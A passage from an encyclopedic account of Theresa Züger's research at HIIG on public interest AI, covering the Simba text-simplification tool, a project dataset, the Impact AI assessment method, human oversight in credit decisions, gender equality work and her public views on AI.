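The project's weak point is deliberation. UNICEF worked with ministries and companies and published contact details, but Züger and Asghari could not easily tell whether affected citizens had any meaningful way to take part. They still count the project as a positive example. This is generous, because they regard deliberation as the only way to identify the public interest and give no rule for how far strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. They list how much deliberation is necessary among their open questions.

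The comparison illustrates the framework well but is a weak test of it. Züger and Asghari knew how SyRI had ended before they applied their conditions to it, and they offer as a hypothesis that the ministry could have avoided this outcome by following those conditions. It is also easier to be open about a map of schools than about a fraud investigation. The figure of 23,100 is the number of schools found, and does not measure how many were connected or whether pupils were better taught.

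### Simba and the other prototypes

The group faced a more demanding test when it tried to meet its own conditions with Simba, which came out of Hewett's research. Simba consists of an online app that simplifies users' own texts and a browser extension that summarises web pages in simpler German. It simplifies text by using shorter words and sentences, and sometimes by adding information to make a connection clearer. In HIIG's *From theory to practice and back again* (2024), Hewett justifies the tool with a 2018 University of Hamburg study, which found that about 12 per cent of German-speaking adults in Germany can read and write simple sentences at most.

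Asghari, Hewett and Züger also studied how common Leichte Sprache, a form of easy-to-read German, is on the German web, and presented a paper on it at the 2023 Web Science conference. Hewett says the group's research showed that public authorities, educational institutions and scientific institutes often exclude a substantial part of the population because the language on their websites is too complex. Hewett thinks officials could also simplify some of their procedures, which a language model cannot do for them.

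Simba runs on Llama-3, a language model from Meta, which the group adjusted with its own examples of simplified text. Hewett chose efficient training techniques to keep emissions down. Team members evaluated the output themselves, partly to ensure fair working conditions for the evaluators. The code, the models and part of the training data are public. But Meta had published little about how it trained Llama-3, so outsiders can examine what HIIG added but little of the underlying model. Hewett concedes that a fully open model would have been ideal, but says Llama-3 produced better results than others the group had tried. The project's dependence on Meta is a little awkward, because the company's news feed had served as the framework's example of a system that fails on equality.

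Co-design was the hardest condition to meet. The group read the literature, talked to experts and consulted researchers with experience of disability and discrimination. Later it exchanged ideas with organisations and potential users. Hewett writes that a more participatory process would have been difficult because of the cost and the complexities of design. She concludes that expectations about participation and sustainability should vary with a project's size, while justification, safeguards, openness and collaboration matter for every project.

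This changes the 2022 framework. The change is defensible for Simba, because people can choose whether to use a free reading aid, while they could not opt out of SyRI. But size is a poor guide to how much participation a system needs, since a small team can also build something that harms people who never chose to use it. The system's power over those people seems a better measure.

Before fact-checkers can assess statements, they have to find those worth examining in a large volume of text. Nenno's project aimed to automate this search with a model that classifies claims. In 2023 he published a dataset for recognising sentences that make a claim to truth. An article about the dataset followed in 2024, along with a separate study of whether datasets for finding claims worth checking carry over to other tasks and subjects. This matters to newsrooms because a model trained on election debates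 may be of little help with health rumours. HIIG describes the planned application as a tool for fact-checkers in German-speaking countries and beyond. Nenno was developing it in consultation with several newsrooms.

Faßbender took up a question that Züger and Asghari had left open: how to turn participation into something a technical team can use. She borrowed the idea of design patterns from architecture, where they are templates for solving recurring problems. She aimed to compile a catalogue of such patterns for data projects, such as one for deciding together who may access the data. In 2024 she and Henderson published a paper that mapped why data projects adopt participatory approaches.

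### The project map and dataset

On 7 December 2022 the group launched publicinterest.ai, a website with a world map of projects and an index of organisations in the field. Efferenn's *When does an AI serve the public interest?* (2022) announced it as a growing resource to which anyone could contribute, with all texts also available in simplified language. The site listed six conditions, including a new one, sustainability, which Züger and Asghari's 2022 article had treated as part of equality between generations. Projects joined the map by filling in a survey. Züger's post *Public Interest AI* (HIIG, 2023) mentions SEACLEAR, which uses robots to collect rubbish from the seabed, and VFRAME, which helps human rights groups analyse conflict zones with image recognition. It also reports that Wikimedia was using the group's ideas to test the public interest orientation of federal data projects.

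Alongside the map, the group compiled a dataset from 2022 to the end of 2024. The researchers found some projects through their professional networks and the rest by entering fixed search terms into a search engine, reviewing the first 20 results and following the links on those pages two levels deep. They recorded 14 attributes for each project, such as its owner, funding, technology and whether it was still active. Two people also matched each project to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that include better health and less inequality. In *Public Interest AI Projects Dataset*, Züger, Asghari and Lübbert (2025) call the dataset the biggest collection of its kind they know of, but say it is not a representative sample.

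They also call the web search replicable, which is too strong. In a later HIIG post, *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025), Lübbert and Züger acknowledge that search results vary with the user's device and location, so nobody could reproduce the collection completely.

Another limitation is that the dataset can't show how many projects would meet the framework's conditions, although in 2022 Züger and Asghari had planned to use a collection of cases to test them. To enter the dataset, a project only had to meet Bozeman's definition and not be driven by profit at its core, and the columns record nothing about deliberation, safeguards or validation. The data can show which fields attract such projects and who pays for them. Classifying projects by the UN goals has also been criticised. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* is sceptical of initiatives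 that set out to "solve" social and political problems with AI, and gives the UN goals as an example. Züger and colleagues say that the goals are not the same as the public interest, and added an eighteenth category for projects that fit none of them.

Züger was more careful in a later dataset, which she published in July 2026 with Sadiem Youssef and Lena Winter for her next project, Impact AI. It builds partly on the earlier collection and contains 98 projects that say they use AI to serve democracy. In HIIG's *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026), the three researchers stress that they recorded only what the projects claim and can neither confirm nor deny that any project has a positive effect.

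### Civic Coding, hype and the group's workshops

The group also studied what such projects need to survive. In 2022 Züger, Faßbender, Kühnlein, Kuper and Katzy-Reinshagen published a study for Civic Coding, a German initiative that supports AI for the common good, with empirical findings and recommendations for supporting these projects. Nenno joined them for a longer working paper on the same subject. In 2023 Civic Coding opened an office to support projects.

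The same five authors followed the study with *Handling the hype* (2023), an article in the technology assessment journal *TATuP* about the implications of AI hype for public interest technology projects. That August, Züger had written that the hype seemed to be rising again since the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023 the group started a fellowship that brought students from technical universities together with NGOs working on public interest AI.

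Asghari and Züger held their first workshop for researchers in the field at the German Conference on AI in Berlin in September 2023, and the second at the same conference in Würzburg a year later. They received 13 submissions for the second workshop and accepted six, according to *Preface for the Workshop on Public Interest AI 2024*. The subjects ranged from infectious diseases and sewer systems to a public interest language model for Dutch.

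### The 2024 special issue and its critics

A week after the Würzburg workshop, the journal *Internet Policy Review* published a special issue on AI systems for the public interest, edited by Züger and Asghari. It contains six research papers, three interviews and two opinion pieces. In *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest*, Züger and Asghari (2024) complain that many developers rely on a "gut feeling" that their project contributes something to society, and that others refuse to define the public interest because no universal definition exists, which leaves critics with no specific definition to dispute. They also observe that many projects never get beyond a prototype because public funding usually ends after a few years and funders then expect the market to take over.

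The editors mainly researched systems designed for a public purpose, but most contributors wrote about governing AI in general, including facial recognition by the police and automated welfare. Margaret Warthon returns to a problem that the Dutch government had raised in defence of SyRI. Officials may refuse to explain an automated decision because they want to prevent people from manipulating the system, and preventing manipulation is also a public interest. Warthon proposes a proportionality test for deciding when such secrecy is justified. The test would be a useful addition to the framework, under which officials should be open but have little guidance when two public interests conflict.

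In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors warn that "public interest AI" could become just a marketing label, because the goals of profit-making companies do not match the public interest. Züger and Asghari's first condition is meant to prevent this by excluding projects that exist mainly for profit. But the framework does not say who should check whether projects meet this condition, and without such checks it cannot prevent misuse of the label.

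Machine learning raises a different difficulty. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, which does not discuss the framework, argues that officials and elected representatives normally work out together what the public interest requires. When a model learns its criteria from data, however, they depend on the structure of that data. A public justification given before the system exists cannot cover criteria that nobody has yet seen. Züger and Asghari can reply that openness to validation lets outsiders compare the results with the justification later. They also hold that some functions should never be automated. Validation addresses errors that reviewers can detect, but officials and representatives still have not chosen the criteria the model learned.

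The most important objection concerns who decides. Züger and Asghari say the affected public should decide through deliberation, but in practice the developers determine who belongs to that public, choose the method and interpret the results. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge decisions together from outside such processes. This requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. The editors agree that AI development has to allow contestation, and their fifth condition already includes a channel to someone who can end a system's use, but that channel belongs to the organisation being challenged. The SyRI case supports Cohen and Suzor, since a coalition of NGOs and an independent court stopped the system.

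## Impact assessment, human oversight and advisory roles, 2024 to 2026

Züger and Asghari's framework did not settle who should check whether a project meets its five conditions. Since 2025 Züger has been working on an answer in Impact AI, a project in which outside researchers assess AI systems that organisations already use. The Volkswagen Foundation (VolkswagenStiftung), a German research funder, is paying for the project from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2029, according to its *Evaluating the Impact of AI for sustainability and public interest*.

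Züger leads Impact AI and has headed the AI & Society Lab since 2020. As of December 2026, she is also HIIG's head of research for Societal Values, Transformation and AI. She probably took up that post between June 2025, when a HIIG biography did not yet mention it, and April 2026, when Döbereiner introduced her by that title in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*. HIIG's *Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence* describes three lines of work under her: what people expect of AI in debates about sustainability, how to develop AI in the public interest, and under what conditions civil society groups can help shape it.

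### How an Impact AI assessment works

Many organisations say they use AI "for good", for example to track endangered species, but few show that the AI made a difference. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) set out a method for examining such projects one at a time. They want to give the public something concrete to debate. They don't certify or label projects as being in the public interest, because they think a community has to keep negotiating what that is. They also don't check legal compliance.

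The method pairs the public interest with sustainability. Züger and her co-authors take this idea from Helmut Weidner, who argued in 2002 that neither concept is enough by itself. People tend to invoke the public interest for a particular community at a particular time, so a project can benefit one town at the expense of other places or later generations. Sustainability covers the whole world and the future, but its environmental, social and economic dimensions can conflict, and the concept offers no good way to settle such conflicts. Public interest theory offers a way to settle them through fair deliberation among the people concerned.

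Züger and colleagues rank neither concept above the other. But within sustainability, they put the environment first, social goals second and economic goals last, arguing that societies and economies depend on a habitable planet.

An assessment can begin only if the project's owners agree. The researchers hold a preliminary conversation, read public information, and ask for funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation. They also talk to independent experts in the field and adapt their questions to the case.

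The method centers on four interviews with 218 questions on 68 topics. The project lead answers questions about the project's governance and sustainability, and a technical lead does the same for the AI system. The researchers ask, for instance, whether the team considered solving the problem without AI, how users can complain, and what the team would do if natural resources, money and infrastructure were scarce. Some questions are leading. One asks whether AI systems "inherently built on practices of extraction and exploitative working conditions" could ever be sustainable or in the public interest. A project lead who uses a commercial language model can hardly answer that without sounding callous or condemning the project.

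The researchers then sort the transcripts and documents by topic and rate the project on each criterion, using a five-point scale from green to red. The January 2026 version had 32 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the researchers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7 | Is there convincing evidence that the project achieved its aims? Is AI a proportionate means? |
| Transparency and participation | 4 | Can third parties validate the system? Did the relevant groups help design it? |
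| Model and data | 4 | Does the model perform well enough for its purpose? |
| Social sustainability | 10 | Does the team protect privacy, prevent discrimination and support good working conditions? |
| Environmental sustainability | 4 | Has the team sufficiently considered energy use, emissions and materials? |
| Economic sustainability | 3 | Does the team share its model and data? Can it keep the project going? |

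The list does not clearly prioritise the environment. Only four criteria concern it, and they are mostly about whether the team has considered its consumption, so a team that has done so could rate fairly well even if its system is wasteful. Züger and colleagues also describe no overall score, so readers have to decide how much a red rating for energy matters beside a green one for the project's goals. That suits researchers who want a public debate, but it means the pairing of public interest and sustainability determines which questions they ask more than how they weigh the answers.

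A more serious weakness is that all four core interviews are with people who work on the project. The researchers interview users and other affected people only where they consider it necessary and relevant. Züger and Asghari had argued that developers cannot determine the public interest by themselves, so one would expect a method built on their framework to require interviews with affected people.

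The closest forerunner is a set of 19 sustainability criteria by Friederike Rohde and colleagues, many of which need little more than a yes or no answer. Züger and colleagues prefer open questions because they learn more from the answers about how a team made its decisions. But the ratings then depend heavily on what an assessor finds "convincing" or "sufficient", and two assessors could easily disagree. To make the ratings more consistent, Züger and colleagues plan to describe a best and a worst case for each criterion.

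### Partners and first cases

HIIG runs Impact AI with Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good, which has its own procedure for assessing what companies contribute to the public interest. The researchers took about eight months to put the method together and first tried it on an AI project at HIIG.

Eleven outside experts advise them on the method and on interpreting the results. HIIG's *Impact AI Project Council* lists Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental costs of AI at the company Hugging Face, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt among them. Another member, Mophat Okinyi, campaigns for better conditions for African tech workers, whose work a project in Berlin or London might otherwise overlook.

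The plan is to study 15 projects in five years. Züger has publicly asked for suggestions, for example at the end of Transformations Community's short profile *Dr. Theresa Züger*. She told Döbereiner that by spring 2026 she and her team had audited two projects by established NGOs, one against disinformation and one on how citizens form political opinions. The next project was to come from digital administration.

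The first published report is on Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. According to HIIG's *Impact AI*, the software monitors the media and picks out claims by journalists and politicians that may be worth checking. Fact-checkers then decide whether the claims are true. The report covers the software's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations. HIIG has experience with this kind of tool because Nenno had been developing one in Züger's previous research group. That experience helps with the technical questions, but researchers who have built such a tool may also be more inclined to accept that the approach makes sense.

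When such software flags a harmless claim, a fact-checker can dismiss it in a few minutes, but an important claim that the software misses may go unnoticed. Its omissions therefore matter at least as much as the claims it flags.

Full Fact AI is one of three case studies on AI and democracy, the project's first theme. The case studies complement the July 2026 collection of democracy projects, which contains only the projects' own statements about themselves. Researchers can test such statements in a case study, but this takes far longer. After two years, three case studies are under way or finished. To reach 15, the team would have to complete four a year from 2027, but HIIG describes its aim as around three a year.

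The method has since changed, and by December 2026 it had seven steps and 25 criteria, all of which HIIG had made freely available. Organisations can use it themselves, but outsiders must conduct or take part in the assessment. HIIG now calls the process an "impact assessment" instead of an "audit", the term used in the January paper. The newer term is more modest and probably more accurate, since the researchers do not check a project against a fixed standard. State, Züger and Winter have also published templates for documenting an AI system's sustainability.

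HIIG is inviting non-profit organisations and companies to apply for an assessment in 2027, provided their system is already running, will stay in use for at least another year and is publicly presented as benefiting society or sustainability. In summer and autumn 2027, fellows from journalism, public institutions and other fields will learn the method and try it on a real case. Participation is voluntary, so an organisation that expects a bad result has little reason to apply. The 15 cases may therefore give too favourable a picture of "AI for good" as a whole.

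### Human oversight in consumer credit

In a separate project, Human in the Loop?, Züger and her colleagues asked how people can make a real difference to automated decisions. They held workshops on lending in April 2024 and January 2025, and one on content moderation in October 2024. HIIG lists a study of consumer credit by Züger, Philipp Mahlow, Daniel Pothmann, Katharina Mosene, Fabian Burmeister, Matthias Kettemann and Wolfgang Schulz. Mahlow presented it in Athens on 24 June 2025 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

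The seven authors systematically assessed the factors that influence human-in-the-loop "figurations" in lending decisions. Sociologists use that word for people who depend on one another. At a bank, an employee who approves a loan relies on a score someone else produced, follows rules a manager wrote, and has limited time for each application.

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A bank could try to satisfy such rules by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice made that harder when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

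If the value of oversight depends on several factors, a regulator learns little from knowing that an employee was involved. It would need to know whether that employee understood the score, had time to look at the file and could overrule the software without trouble from a manager. It would also help to know how often employees depart from the recommendation, though a low figure could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is really checking.

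In 2025, Züger, Mahlow, Pothmann and Mosene wrote a practical report on lending for the financial sector. That May, colleagues including Mahlow and Mosene took an escape game to re:publica, a digital conference in Berlin. The game was about whether people or machines should make decisions.

Oversight plays a smaller part in Impact AI than one might expect from this work. None of the 32 criteria of January 2026 was specifically about oversight. The term appeared only in an optional follow-up question about safeguards, although Züger told Döbereiner that oversight was one of the aspects that play a role.

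### Gender equality and women in technology

The international project Women* in Tech aimed to build networks for and by women and to change the culture of the technology sector. After the papers on Ecuador, Cambodia and Mexico, Züger, Spitz and Mosene turned to Mauritania. Züger lectured on the ethics and future of AI at Nouakchott Modern University on 2 November 2023, and two days later the project held a meeting in the city where interest groups discussed women in the country's technology sector. The three published their position paper for the meeting in English and French in 2024. Spitz and Züger also recorded a podcast with three guests about the obstacles women face there.

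The paper on Cambodia was for an "ideathon", an event for developing ideas, and those on Mexico and Mauritania served as preparation for discussions between interest groups. In May 2023 Züger took part in "Technology is Never (Gender) Neutral", a Berlin roundtable with Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission.

Her current project on the subject, AI and Gender Equality, is a review of existing research to identify the main problems in how AI relates to structural gender inequality, gaps in the research, and areas where policymakers and practitioners could act. Women* in Tech dealt mainly with who works in the industry, but a review of this kind can also cover how AI systems affect women who have no part in building them.

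At a conference of the German labour ministry and the Federal Employment Agency on 5 November 2025, Züger spoke about how technology can promote gender equality. Two days later, she joined an expert discussion with the ministry. HIIG continued the theme in autumn 2026 with "KI braucht Frauen" ("AI needs women"), a panel on AI's effects on equality (*Paneldiskussion*, 2026).

### Offices and policy events

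Züger is deputy chair of the German UNESCO Commission's expert committee on communication and information. She presented her work on public interest AI to the committee in November 2022. She also co-founded the Public Interest AI Network with FARI, a Brussels institute for AI and the common good. She had given a keynote at FARI's conference in November 2024 and joined a roundtable on AI and democracy there the next day.

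She also helps decide which projects receive money and recognition. She sits on the jury of the Berlin Senate's Deep Tech Award, and HIIG lists her as a juror for the Civic Innovation Fund, a competition for digital places and the short film competition AIsolation. In September 2024 she reviewed applications for a labour ministry programme that funds AI for the common good in the world of work. She has also served on the ethics board of MI4People, which the Impact AI paper cites as an example of the "AI for good" movement. These roles give her a close view of the field, but they could create conflicts of interest if Impact AI assessed a project she had helped select or advise.

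In February 2025 Züger attended three events around the AI Action Summit in Paris. The civic organisation Make.org hosted the first, on 10 February. The next day she attended a forum on sustainable AI at the French ministry for ecological transition and a meeting on how cities' use of AI fits with global rules. On 28 March she joined an online European Commission plenary on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies that develop large models comply with the AI Act. HIIG lists her as an expert participant at all of these events, but this doesn't show that she influenced the results. She also met representatives of the chip company NVIDIA twice that winter, once to discuss trustworthy AI and once with its head of sustainability.

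On 21 July 2025 she and Can Şimşek held a workshop at HIIG called "From Rejection to Regulation: Mapping the Landscape of AI Resistance". In the title, "resistance" covers both refusing to use AI and wanting laws to limit it. HIIG lists the workshop among the activities of Impact AI, where the researchers also ask whether a project needs AI at all.

### Public views on AI, 2025 and 2026

Züger told Döbereiner that it is far too simple to think of AI as a tool that people can use well or badly. The term covers very different technologies, which depend on data centres, mines and workers whom users never see. Even a charity with an admirable purpose relies on that industry. But she also said that nobody can blame AI itself for anything, because people always decide to use it. The two remarks are consistent if responsibility extends beyond the user to those who build, supply and finance the system.

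She directs her environmental criticism mainly at generative AI, which produces text, images or code and tends to need a lot of energy, water and minerals. She is more favourable to older kinds of machine learning that recognise patterns, and mentions their use in observing animals and planning reforestation. But she warns of rebound effects, where a company may save energy with AI in one department and then expand in another, so that its total consumption does not fall.

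Winter and Züger (2025) complain in *Blind spot sustainability* that reliable data on AI's environmental footprint are lacking. In their article on HIIG's blog, they make the same objection about projects that protect the environment, because nobody has robust figures for what these gain and consume over their whole life cycle. The lack of figures limits the defence of such projects, but it also means Züger cannot show that a given project does more harm than good. She says that such effects can be judged only project by project.

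She sees the burdens as unfairly distributed. Many of the people who label data and moderate content work for low pay and under severe psychological stress, often in poorer countries, while Western countries, above all the United States, profit. She notes that some researchers call this a new form of colonialism.

Züger told Döbereiner that very powerful people behind the AI industry, particularly in the United States, are advancing anti-democratic ideologies. She gave the example of replacing the state apparatus with automation, a goal she attributed to Elon Musk and others. She said people had been actively pursuing it since Donald Trump's second term began. In an undated article by RESET, an online sustainability magazine, she says the industry puts market interests ahead of the social effects of its systems.

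She has also discussed the subject in public, at a Berlin book launch on AI and "the new fascism" in February 2026 and on a Weizenbaum Conference panel in June about whether big technology companies had taken over politics. She wants people to know about these conditions and to change them through politics or their own habits, but she does not conclude that they should stop using AI. She thinks Europe has the chance and the responsibility to develop a democratic and sustainable alternative.

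Züger made her clearest public comment on severe AI risk in a 19 September 2026 interview with the Berlin newspaper taz (Bergt 2026, *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*). The headline quotes her as saying that the main problem is irresponsibility. According to the newspaper's summary, she argues that technology executives who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility, and that AI for the common good is needed instead. This criticizes the executives' motives but does not settle whether the danger they describe is real, since an executive could use either a real or an exaggerated risk to distract from present harms.
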